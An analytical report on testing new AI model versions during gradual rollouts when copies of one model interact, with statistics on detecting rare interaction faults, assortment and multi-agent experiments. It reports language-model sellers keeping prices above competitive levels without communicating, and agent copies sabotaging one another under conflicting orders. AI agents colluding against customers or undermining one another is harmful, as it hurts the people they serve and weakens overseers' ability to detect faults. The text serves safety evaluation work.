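In one of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran, so a test of single agents would have shown almost no difference between the models. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models.

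The versions also behaved differently in the game-building experiment. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposals to add code to the shared project) and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them. The share of proposals added to the project fell as Anthropic raised the number of agents from 10 to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared files and completed most of its proposals. A fleet split evenly between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 might work like either one or worse than both.

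Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared newer models with their predecessors in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in a population of 12 where successful strategies spread. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 66% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies but only 22% with those of its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini. For Claude, the figure fell from 36% with 3.5 Sonnet to 12% with Sonnet 4.6. (The figures for the older models come from an earlier study that used the same method.)

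The Claude result reversed when the experiment flipped 10% of moves at random to imitate mistakes. Aggression then took over in 41% of runs with the older model's strategies and 60% with the newer one's. So the same upgrade can look like an improvement or a deterioration depending on how often agents make errors. Zúñiga Bolívar also found that the outcome correlated more strongly with a model's developer than with its generation. This suggests that successive versions differ less than rival companies' models do, though Anthropic's tests suggest that the differences between versions can still be large.

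### Experiments with mixed groups

Only a few studies vary the mix of models. The previous section described two of them. In one, larger models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated with their copies but not with a small model. In the other, Huynh and colleagues filled six-player tables with two models in different proportions. Most of the other studies concern prices, because economists have long studied whether pricing software raises them.

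The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article of the same title, they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

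Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect higher profits anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the adoption rate across a station's whole brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and in those markets they were almost 40% higher than where none had. (The figure of 28% that Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, quote for markets with two stations goes back to an earlier draft.)

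This is close to a pure interaction effect. Margins did not rise when only one of two stations used the software, so δ made up nearly the whole increase. A trial at a random 5% of stations would put the software at both stations in only one of every 400 two-station markets. Clark and Ershov also describe how the software may have kept prices up by making undercutting less profitable. Where every station had adopted it, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own.

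However, the study only compares stations that used the software with stations that did not. The researchers could not observe which product each station used, so two adopters may have run the same algorithm or different ones. Clark and Ershov say that regulators need to find out which, because the two cases call for different policies. For an AI developer, the result is evidence about copies only if the adopters ran the same algorithm.

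In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested four simple learning algorithms in five simulated markets with two sellers each. They ran every pairing ten times in each market, for 250,000 steps per run. Only one algorithm, from the UCB (upper confidence bound) family, kept prices well above the competitive level, and only when both sellers used it. UCB algorithms choose the price with the highest estimated profit after adding a bonus for prices they have rarely tried. When a UCB seller faced any of the other algorithms, prices ended at or near the competitive level.

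Bichler and colleagues cite earlier work by Hansen and others to explain this. Two UCB sellers can end up testing prices in step, so each learns what a high price earns when its rival also charges a high price, but gets few chances to learn how much it could gain by undercutting. This leads to high prices even though neither algorithm has any concept of cooperation. If a UCB algorithm gradually replaced one of the others, the mixed markets would look competitive until two UCB sellers met. The effect weakened considerably with more than three sellers, and it varied a lot between runs even with two. These algorithms are far simpler than language models, whose training already shapes their behavior in the first round.

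Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up markets with four sellers, each run by a small, cheap language model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The models came from four companies. Some markets had four copies of one model, others had two copies each of two models, and one type had all four models. Each type of market ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and the sellers could not communicate. Lee measured profits on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopoly would earn.

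Lee reports both pure markets for each mixture, so we can calculate a four-seller counterpart of δ by adding the values for the two pure markets and subtracting twice the value for the mixed market.

| Models | Four of the first | Two of each | Four of the second | Counterpart of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.79 | −0.33 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.24 | −0.50 |
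| Gemini, GPT | 0.72 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.24 | +0.37 |
| Claude, GPT | 0.79 | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| GPT, DeepSeek | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.24 | +0.31 |

Whether sellers earn more or less in a mixed market depends on which models meet. When Gemini was in the mixture, the sellers earned more than the average of the two pure markets. Gemini opened at the highest price and settled highest, and the other sellers priced just below it. Sellers in the other three mixtures earned less than the average of their pure markets. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across all pure markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. The market with all four models had an index of only 0.02, but even that result is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The individual values in the table are rough because each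 market had 20 runs and the results varied between runs.

So copies of a language model do not always collude more than mixed groups do. Lee notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found no stronger collusion in same-model pairs, in a game where two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a difference in model size can strengthen collusion, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows it.

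Some effects of a new model appear even when its copies are mixed with other models. Prices settled in 19 of 20 all-Claude markets but in none of the all-GPT markets, where they usually drifted above even the monopoly level. With two sellers of each kind, prices settled in only three runs, so two GPT sellers were enough to make most markets unstable. Lee did not test a single GPT seller among three Claude sellers, the mixture a small rollout would mostly produce.

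Lee's results also give a real example of a misleading comparison between versions. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Gemini sellers by undercutting Gemini's high price. But in all-Gemini markets, sellers earned 72% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with only 24% in all-DeepSeek markets. A company that wanted higher profits and compared the two models in the same market would mistakenly pick DeepSeek, which earns less when every seller is a copy of it, though customers would benefit.

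These comparisons involve models from different companies, and one company's old and new versions are probably more alike. None of the studies here ran the experiment closest to a real rollout, which would put two successive versions into the same task in every proportion, including one new agent among several old ones.

### Different contexts and useful effects

Laboratory copies are more alike than agents in ordinary use, which Anthropic notes will have different histories. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, supporting software and instructions, a combination that is rare in practice.

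Different contexts could make identical choices much less common. Suppose agents' contexts fall into ten equally common kinds, and each version has a different favourite choice in each kind. Two agents then pick the same favourite only if their contexts are also of the same kind, so the rate of matching choices falls to a tenth, and δ falls with it. But a company's fleet may share one set of instructions and tools, and its agents may all respond to the same event, such as a failed server. Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Different contexts probably help less with queues and prices, where agents with different histories can have the same incentive.

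Some effects between copies are also useful, such as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The truces between Mythos 5 agents prevented damage that earlier models would probably have kept doing.

Anthropic also found benefits when it gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review one another's findings. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. On Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its finds lay outside the core code to which Anthropic had restricted the separate agents. Within that core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group and the separate agents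 had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so much of the benefit came from finding different flaws. Anthropic compared copies working together with copies working alone, and did not test whether a group of mixed versions would have found more.

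## How much exposure a rollout needs

A developer can't learn from published experiments how large δ is for its own old and new versions, so it has to measure δ during the rollout. How long that takes depends on how often copies interact and on whether the developer wants to rule out a rare fault or detect a change in an average.

### Ruling out a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share λ of encounters between copies, independently in each encounter. The chance of seeing no fault in n encounters is (1 − λ)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996, rounded). A team that has seen n encounters without a fault can therefore exclude any rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

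Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, 100 operations without a complication exclude only complication rates above 3%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents work, uses the rule to set its number of tests. Showing that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time takes a few hundred runs without damage.

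During a rollout, an encounter counts towards n only if every agent in it runs the new version. A share p^k of encounters among k agents meet this condition, so the fleet needs about 3/(λp^k) encounters in total. The table shows how long it takes to rule out a fault that appears in 1 in 10,000 encounters of a given kind. It assumes random mixing, a million two-agent encounters a day and, for the last column, a million three-agent encounters a day.

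| Rollout fraction | One new agent, one old | Two new agents | Three new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 days | 300 days | 30,000 days |
| 2% | 18 hours | 75 days | 3,750 days |
| 5% | 7.6 hours | 12 days | 240 days |
| 10% | 4 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| 20% | 2.3 hours | 18 hours | 3.8 days |
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 2.9 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 100% | – | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |

At a 1% rollout, excluding the fault takes a day and a half in mixed encounters, about ten months between two copies, and 82 years among three copies. A fleet with a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long in every cell. These times assume that the team notices every incident, and they double if its monitoring catches only half.

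The LinkedIn schedule that Cortez and colleagues describe does better than a long stay at 1% because the new model's share keeps rising. Over its five days, from 1% to 20%, this fleet would produce 53,000 encounters between two copies of the new model, enough to exclude a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, but 40,000 of them would occur on the last day. It would produce only about 9,100 encounters among three copies, enough to exclude rates above 1 in 3,000. If the fleet formed a million groups of five a day, only about 330 over the five days would be all-new, so a fault in almost 1% of such groups could still go unseen.

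*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if a harm is rare enough compared with the number of trials an evaluator can run, finding no harms is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The evaluator then needs another kind of evidence, because no feasible benchmark would be big enough. In a rollout, the number of trials depends on p. Two weeks at 1% produce 1,400 encounters between two copies, which can exclude only harm rates above about 1 in 470.

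Each trial may reveal more if testers estimate the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, rather than only counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The largest estimated probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which allows forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test used.

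Going from 5% to full deployment multiplies encounters between two copies by 400, which is within that range, but going from 1% multiplies them by 10,000. A team would also have to estimate how likely each encounter was to go wrong, which is probably harder when the outcome depends on two agents and their histories than when it depends on one prompt. The team would need to study encounters between copies, since mixed encounters may never produce the fault.

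### The chance of seeing a fault once

A team may find it easier to start from the harm it wants to avoid. Suppose a fault in interactions between two copies would cause 100 incidents a day at full deployment. At rollout fraction p, it would cause 100p² a day, regardless of how many encounters the fleet has. At 1%, that is one incident every 100 days on average, or 0.14 expected incidents in two weeks. The chance of at least one incident in those two weeks is 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13%.

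At a 5% rollout, the chance rises to 97%, and at 10% the fault is almost certain to appear. If the fault needs three copies instead of two, the chance in two weeks is 0.14% at a 1% rollout, 16% at 5% and 75% at 10%. These are the chances that an incident happens, and someone still has to recognise it. An engineer who sees one broken build among thousands of ordinary ones may not ask which versions were involved.

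By the rule of three, T days without an incident at rollout fraction p rule out, with 95% confidence, only those faults involving k copies that would cause more than 3/(Tp^k) incidents a day at full deployment. For a fault involving two copies, two weeks without an incident at 1% rollout give a limit of about 2,100 incidents a day.

That figure is the largest number of daily incidents consistent with the evidence at 95% confidence, and a team that treated it as a forecast might never release anything. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that such caution can backfire when people carry an upper bound into later predictions and decisions, and that they should combine the data with what they already know. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution called a prior. The paper also warns that supposedly neutral priors can produce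 conflicting results. In the 1% example, two common ones lead to forecasts of about 710 and 360 incidents a day.

An informative prior gives a much more reassuring forecast, but the rollout contributes very little to it. Suppose a team's experience with earlier versions counts as much as having seen one incident in 100,000 encounters between copies, which implies 10 incidents a day at full deployment. Adding 1,400 clean encounters changes this to one in 101,400, or 9.9 incidents a day. Nearly all the reassurance comes from assuming that the new version behaves like its predecessors. That assumption can be reasonable, for example after a small change to the instructions. But Anthropic's groups of agents behaved very differently from one version to the next, so I would not rely on it for a new model.

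### Detecting a change in an average

Many effects between copies are small changes in averages rather than rare faults. For example, jobs may take a little longer or builds may break slightly more often. To detect these effects, the team has to compare averages. Let M be the total number of two-agent encounters and σ the standard deviation of their outcomes. The average outcome of n independent encounters has variance σ²/n.

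*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the variance of an interaction estimated from four groups as the sum of the four groups' variances. Here, the groups are new–new, new–old, old–new and old–old, with the order of the two mixed groups assigned arbitrarily. Each mixed group has a share p(1 − p) of the encounters. If σ is the same in every group, the variance of the estimated δ is

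(σ²/M) × [1/p² + 2/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p)²] = σ²/(Mp²(1 − p)²).

At p = 1%, the three terms in the square brackets are 10,000, 202 and 1, so nearly all the uncertainty about δ comes from the few encounters between copies. This is an example of the textbook's general point that the smallest group largely determines the variance, even when the total sample is large.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, σ/(p(1 − p)√M). An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size for a test at the usual 5% significance level to find it 80% of the time, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. When p is small, the smallest interaction effect that a team can reliably detect is therefore about

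2.8σ/(p√M).

The new version's ordinary effect, Y_NO − Y_OO, is much easier to detect, because estimating it requires only mixed and old–old encounters. Its smallest detectable size is about 2σ/√(pM). Halving the rollout fraction doubles the smallest detectable δ but raises the smallest detectable ordinary effect by 41%. To keep the same sensitivity at half the rollout fraction, a team needs four times as many encounters for δ and twice as many for the ordinary effect.

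For example, if incidents occur in about 1% of encounters, σ is about 0.1. In a two-week rollout at 1%, with 14 million total encounters, the team could reliably detect an ordinary effect of 0.05 percentage points, but only an interaction effect of 0.75 points or more. If copies had incidents in 1.5% of their encounters with each other, and the rate in all other encounters stayed at 1%, the team would probably miss the difference. With a 10% rollout, the smallest detectable δ falls to 0.08 points.

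Interactions are hard to measure even in a balanced experiment. With half the sample in each condition, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times the sample, the figure in the title of *You need 16 times the sample size*. A 50% rollout is balanced in the same way, and the formula above gives the same standard error for the interaction, 4σ/√M. At 1%, the standard error is about 25 times as large, so matching the precision of a 50% rollout would take about 640 times as many encounters.

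A significant result from an underpowered test also tends to overstate the effect. In one of the post's examples, a study has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true effect. So if a team finds an interaction between copies in a 1% rollout, it should take the warning seriously but expect the estimated size to be too large.

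### Comparing the arms instead

This assumes that the team sorts encounters by the versions of both agents. If it only compares the new arm's average with the old arm's, the interaction effect contributes only pδ to the difference. Even if the team knew that the ordinary effect was zero, the smallest detectable δ would scale as 1/p^1.5. At p = 1%, it would be about seven times as large as in the direct analysis, and making up the difference would take 50 times as many encounters.

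In practice the ordinary effect is unknown, and it can hide the interaction completely, as in the earlier invented example where the new version was worse only among its copies. With a million encounters a day at p = 1%, the comparison between arms would have an 80% chance of finding the new version significantly safer after about six days. Sorting the same logs by both agents' versions would give the same chance of finding the harmful interaction after about five days.

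Comparing the arms at several stages can separate the two effects without sorting encounters. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn experiment in which the difference between the arms shrank as the treatment reached more of a competitive marketplace. If units did not affect one another, the difference should have stayed about the same apart from noise. The paper develops a formal test from this observation, and LinkedIn uses the test to screen its marketplace experiments.

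In the two-agent case, the difference between the arms changes by (p₂ − p₁)δ when the rollout grows from p₁ to p₂. Testing for this change requires no record of who met whom, which helps when agents affect one another through prices or queues, but it is much less sensitive than a direct comparison. With an incident rate of about 1% and a million encounters a day, a week at 1% followed by a week at 5% could reliably detect a δ of about 2 percentage points. A direct comparison using only the week at 5% could detect 0.22 points. The staged comparison is also valid only if outside events, such as a busy week, affect both arms equally.

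A better estimator would not make up for the shortage of same-version interactions. Karwa and colleagues prove that any estimator that is unbiased for all possible outcomes has a worst-case variance that grows with the inverse of the probability of the rarest condition it compares. Under independent assignment, the sample needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of other units that affect each one. A team can avoid this by assuming a relationship between mixed and same-version outcomes, but its answer then depends on that assumption being right. It can also redesign the test to change which units interact.

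### Repeated encounters

The required exposures are underestimates if the same few agents keep meeting. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, a 1% rollout upgrades ten, which form only 45 pairs. If the whole fleet has a million encounters a day, those pairs would meet about 27,000 times in 300 days, or 600 times each. If a fault depends on a particular combination of tasks and instructions, a pair's 600th meeting may add little to what the first revealed. In the extreme case, the team has 45 independent observations instead of 27,000, and can only exclude a fault that affects more than about one pair in 15. The evidence is more varied when agents change tasks often. For averages, the analysis of Karwa and colleagues includes a separate variance term for units whose sets of contacts overlap.

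### Protection against harm

During the rollout, this shortage of encounters also limits the harm they do. The fault that would cause 100 incidents a day at full deployment causes one every 100 days at 1% and one a day at 10%. If the team needs a day to notice a problem and switch back, the small rollout prevents almost all the damage that a full release would have done in that day.

However, the expected number of incidents while gathering this evidence is the same at every rollout fraction. Excluding a fault at rate λ takes about 3/λ encounters between copies, and if the fault has that rate, those encounters produce three incidents on average. A lower fraction spreads the incidents over a longer time, which helps only if the team waits that long. If it stops after two weeks at 1%, it has avoided harm mostly because few of the encounters it needed as evidence have taken place.

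Common methods for planning rollouts don't account for this trade-off. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage. The team sets a budget for total harm and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm estimates the new version's effect and makes the next stage as large as the remaining budget allows, up to 50% of users. The paper assumes no interference between users, so harm per treated user should be about the same at every stage.

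When copies affect one another, harm per new agent rises with p, and an early stage with few incidents can lead the algorithm to underestimate the risk of expanding. In the invented example, given enough data at 1%, the algorithm would estimate that the new version reduces harm and could go straight to 50%. Encounters between copies would then be 2,500 times as common, and the fleet's incident rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.45%. The comparison between arms would show the problem almost immediately, but half the fleet would already be running the new version.

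The last step is often large as well. Going from 10% to 100% multiplies the number of new agents by 10, encounters between two copies by 100, and encounters among three copies by 1,000. If the fleet has a million encounters of each size a day, then by the rule of three, a week without incidents at 10% does not rule out a two-copy fault that would cause 43 incidents a day at full deployment, or a three-copy fault that would cause 430. The fully upgraded fleet would match that week's two-copy encounters in under two hours and its three-copy encounters in ten minutes. It would match the two-copy encounters from two weeks at 1% in two minutes.

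## When encounters are not random

The exposure times so far assume random mixing, which is often wrong for AI agents. When an agent starts three others to help with a task, all four usually run the same version. A company may also adopt a new model for a whole department at once. Copies of a new version can therefore meet far more often than p² implies, and a fault in how they interact can surface much sooner. However, most of these extra encounters are between agents that work for the same owner.

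### The assortment formula

Assortment, r, measures how far same-version encounters exceed random mixing. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) uses a simple model of it, in which an individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population with probability 1 − r. A new-version agent then meets a copy with probability

r + (1 − r)p.

When r is 0, this is p, as under random mixing. When r is 1, agents meet only their own version. New-version agents are a fraction p of the fleet, so the share of all two-agent encounters that are between copies is

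p[r + (1 − r)p] = p² + rp(1 − p).

At p = 1% and r = 0.2, 0.21% of two-agent encounters are between copies, about 21 times the 0.01% expected if encounters were random. The table gives the number of encounters between copies per million two-agent encounters.

| Rollout fraction | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 595 | 2,080 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 4,875 | 12,000 | 26,250 | 50,000 |
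| 10% | 10,000 | 14,500 | 28,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 48,000 | 72,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |

For small p, the term rp(1 − p) is almost proportional to p, and it exceeds p² when p is below r/(1 + r), which is about 17% for r = 0.2. At that value of r, expanding a rollout from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the encounters between copies instead of quadrupling them. In a fleet with a million encounters a day, a 1% rollout takes 14 days to rule out a fault that appears in 1 in 10,000 encounters between copies, compared with 300 days under random mixing.

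Assortment makes even more difference to larger groups. If a share r of groups of k agents run a single version and the rest form at random, the share made up entirely of new agents is rp + (1 − r)p^k. For five agents at p = 1% and r = 0.2, that is one group in 500, compared with one in ten billion if every group forms at random. The earlier figure of 27 years for an all-new team of a lead agent and four search agents holds only if the lead recruits the search agents at random from the whole fleet. If they always run the lead's version, a million such teams a day would include 10,000 all-new ones.

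Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert note in *Positive and negative selective assortment* that when each individual has exactly one partner, r equals Wright's F, a standard measure of non-random mating in genetics. Recessive conditions are more common among the children of cousins because two copies of a rare gene are more likely to come together. Similarly, when r is high, copies of a new model meet more often, so a fault in how they interact appears sooner.

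Assortment can also be negative. Copies never meet when r = −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.01 at a 1% rollout and −1 at 50%. The lower limit is close to zero at 1% because a new agent under random mixing meets a copy only once in 100 encounters. Newman similarly notes in *Mixing patterns in networks* that a network with no links between similar nodes is normally closer to random than one with only such links. A small rollout can therefore contain no encounters between copies even when r looks negligible.

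The formula needs a correction if new-version agents are more active than old ones, which is likely when the heaviest users upgrade first. Newman counts the ends of connections instead of individuals, and the same approach works here. If each new-version agent has c times as many encounters as an old one, p should be replaced by the new version's share of places in encounters:

q = cp/(1 − p + cp).

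With c = 3, a 1% rollout fills 2.9% of the places. Under random mixing, copies then meet in 0.09% of encounters, almost nine times the uncorrected figure. When r = 0.2, they meet in 0.66% of encounters, about three times the uncorrected figure.

Without this correction, differences in activity can look like differences in preference. Izquierdo and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, in which the first meets its own type 70% of the time and the second only 40%. Both figures fit r = 0.1 if the first type is twice as active and so fills two thirds of the places, even though the first type seems to seek out its own kind and the second to avoid it.

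### What brings copies together

Delegation is the strongest source of assortment. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, a root agent creates subagents, gives them tasks and combines their results. According to the documentation, the subagents use the same model as the request that started them. Within such a team, r is therefore 1, whatever the rollout fraction. By default, up to three subagents can work at once, but developers can raise this limit, and subagents can create their own subagents.

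Claude Code has a similar default. According to Anthropic's current guide, a subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it unless someone chooses another, and any subagents it starts inherit its model. If a conversation runs on Opus 4.7 and a subagent's settings specify only "opus", the subagent also runs on 4.7, even if that name now refers to a later version elsewhere.

These defaults can change. In October 2025, Anthropic's guide listed Sonnet as the default for subagents, whatever model the main conversation used. A new version of Opus would then have reached many lead agents but not their subagents. So a developer can't assume that r is the same as in its last rollout, even if customers use the product in the same way.

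Organisations are another source of assortment. In May 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, began letting large customers choose which models each organisation within the company may use. In July, it began letting them give extra models to particular teams, for example by job role or for early experiments. Under the default policy in GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026), most new models become available automatically, but administrators can switch them off. People still choose among the models they are allowed to use, so assortment within a company is probably well below 1.

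Developers also stage releases by price, task and region. In November 2026, OpenAI brought a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's Chat Tab* (2026) lists only paid plans as receiving it. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that the release was gradual and that access for Enterprise customers also depended on their administrators. It also reports that OpenAI's work and coding tools had received GPT-6.2 models six days earlier. Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra model upgrade with improved speed and lower cost* reports that GPT-6.1 Terra appeared only in the work and coding tools, and that its availability depended on plan, region and workspace settings.

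Staging by group creates assortment only if agents in the same group also meet one another more often. Suppose a share w of encounters take place within a group and the rest are random across the fleet. If pg is the new version's share in group g, then

r = w × Var(pg)/(p(1 − p)),

where Var is the variance across groups, weighted by their size. If a developer upgrades whole accounts at a time, the variance is p(1 − p) and r is simply w, the share of encounters that stay within one account. For a release by price, suppose a fifth of agents are on paid plans, a quarter of those run the new version, and no free agents do. The rollout fraction is then 5%. If agents met only others on the same kind of plan, r would be 0.21, but if they meet regardless of plan, it is zero. A seller's agent in a market has little reason to care what its customer's agent costs to run. Task type probably matters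 more, since coding agents meet in shared repositories.

Agents might also choose partners that run their own version. Izquierdo and colleagues analyse a model in which each individual looks at several candidates and picks one of its own type if it can. With ten candidates and a 1% rollout, a new agent finds a copy 9.6% of the time. When the rollout share p is small, this chance is about 10p, so about 10p² of all choices pair two copies of the new model. Partner choice therefore makes these encounters about ten times as common as random pairing would, but their share still falls with the square of p, because an agent can only choose a copy that is among its candidates. This limit doesn't apply to a lead agent that creates its own helpers.

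The combined effect in practice is unclear. Kundu and colleagues believe that agents in strategic encounters already often run on the same model family, partly because users pick from the few most capable models. But they give no figure for the share of encounters, and one family can include both the old version and the new one.

### What keeps copies apart

In a market with several providers, many encounters involve another company's agents. If a company's fleet makes up 30% of a market, then during a 5% rollout the new version runs 1.5% of the market's agents. With random mixing, two copies meet in about 0.02% of encounters during the rollout and in 9% after full deployment. Other providers make encounters between copies rarer at both stages, but full deployment still makes them 400 times as common.

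Some teams use a different model to check an agent's work, or a cheaper one for simple jobs. In Claude Code, the built-in agent that searches a codebase runs on Opus for many users even when the main conversation runs on the newer Fable, and users can send routine tasks to the smaller Haiku. If a team keeps this arrangement after the upgrade, the new version will still work with a different model, and the rollout tests that combination well.

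Keeping canary agents apart from each other is riskier because the separation ends with the rollout. A cautious developer might allow only one new-version agent in any repository or job queue, to limit the damage it could do. Copies then never meet, and r stays at its lower limit however long the rollout lasts. At full deployment, every repository and queue fills with copies. If the developer instead put all the canary agents in one separate environment, they would meet only other copies. Some of the test designs discussed later are based on this idea.

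### Teammates and strangers

A single value of r can average over two different kinds of encounter. In a fleet with a million two-agent encounters a day, suppose 200,000 are between agents on the same owner's team, which always run the same version, and the other 800,000 are between agents of different owners, which mix at random. Overall, r is 0.2. Each day there are 200,000p encounters between teammates that both run the new version, and 800,000p² between agents of different owners that both run it.

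| Rollout fraction | Copies on one team | Copies with different owners | Different owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 17% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 29% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 32,000 | 44% |
| 100% | 200,000 | 800,000 | 80% |

Two weeks of a 1% rollout without a fault provide about 29,000 encounters between copies. If the developer pooled them all, it could use the rule of three to exclude fault rates above 1 in 9,700. But only 1,120 of these encounters are between copies with different owners, so for that group the developer can exclude only rates above about 1 in 370. Excluding a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 for that group would take more than a year.

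There are good reasons to expect copies to treat strangers differently from teammates, which would make pooling more harmful. Teammates share a goal, and the root agent knows how it has divided the work. It can send a subagent new information, interrupt it or give it another task. Teammates also share a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions an agent follows. If two subagents get in each other's way, the root agent or the user can decide which should yield, but nobody has that authority over two strangers' agents.

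Teams also tend to avoid the conflicts over shared resources that strangers run into. OpenAI recommends using a single agent when several would compete for the same changeable resource, such as a file they all need to edit. Claude Code can give each subagent its own copy of a repository. Strangers often aren't separated this way, because a market or a job queue works only if everybody uses the same one.

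In Anthropic's migration experiment, copies sabotaged one another because they had conflicting orders. A lead agent with one user would have no reason to give its helpers conflicting orders, so thousands of successful projects by such teams would provide little evidence about what happens when different users' instructions conflict.

Encounters between teammates still provide some evidence. If copies misread one another's messages or accept one another's false claims too easily, the problem will probably show up in teams as well as among strangers. Some faults may even be more common in teams, because teammates share more instructions and history, which may make them more likely to make identical mistakes. A fault found in a team is therefore a reason to look for it among strangers, but finding no faults in teams is little evidence of how copies behave when their interests conflict.

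The difference can decide whether a comparison between versions gives the right answer. With assortment, the earlier formula for the difference between the new and old arms becomes

(1 + r)(Y_NO − Y_OO) + [r + (1 − r)p]δ.

When r = 1, this equals the total effect, since each version already encounters only its own copies. In the earlier invented example, where copies had incidents in 3.0% of their encounters with each other, the new version looked safer in any rollout below about 4.5%. With r = 0.2, it looks worse by 0.34 percentage points at a 1% rollout, so the developer can see almost from the start that it is less safe.

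But this assumes that copies on the same team have incidents as often as copies with different owners. Suppose instead that the 3.0% rate applies only to copies with different owners, and that copies on the same team have incidents in 0.8% of encounters. At a 1% rollout, the new version then has an incident rate of 0.90% and the old one 1.00%. The new version looks about 10% safer, but full deployment would raise the fleet's rate from 1.0% to 2.56%. The thousands of encounters between copies that assortment adds make the misleading result look better supported.

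### Estimating r from logs

If the logs record both agents' versions in each encounter, the developer can easily estimate r by taking the share of new agents' partners that are new and subtracting the share of old agents' partners that are new. In the fleet above, a day at 1% produces 2,080 encounters between new agents, 15,840 mixed ones and 982,080 between old agents. Each encounter has two places. New agents fill 20,000 places and have a new partner in 4,160 of them, or 20.8%. Old agents fill 1,980,000 places and have a new partner in 15,840, or 0.8%, so r = 0.2. Because the calculation counts places instead of agents, it needs no separate correction for activity.

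Newman's general formula also works for a fleet running more than two versions at once. It subtracts the same-type share expected under random mixing from the observed share, then divides by 1 minus the expected share. With two versions, it gives the same answer as the subtraction above. Newman found r = 0.59 for American college football in the 2000 season, where teams mostly play others in their own conference, and r = 0.62 for sexual partnerships by race in a San Francisco study.

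Newman estimates the uncertainty in r by removing one connection at a time, recalculating r and adding up the squared changes, a method called the jackknife. In the example, the standard error is about 0.004 for a day's million encounters and would be about 0.04 for 10,000, which is still small enough to distinguish an r of 0.2 from zero. These figures are for independent encounters. When the same teams meet repeatedly, a developer should probably leave out one account at a time instead of one encounter.

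The logs should also record who owns each agent. In this fleet, r is 1 among teammates and 0 among strangers, so the overall value of 0.2 isn't accurate for either group.

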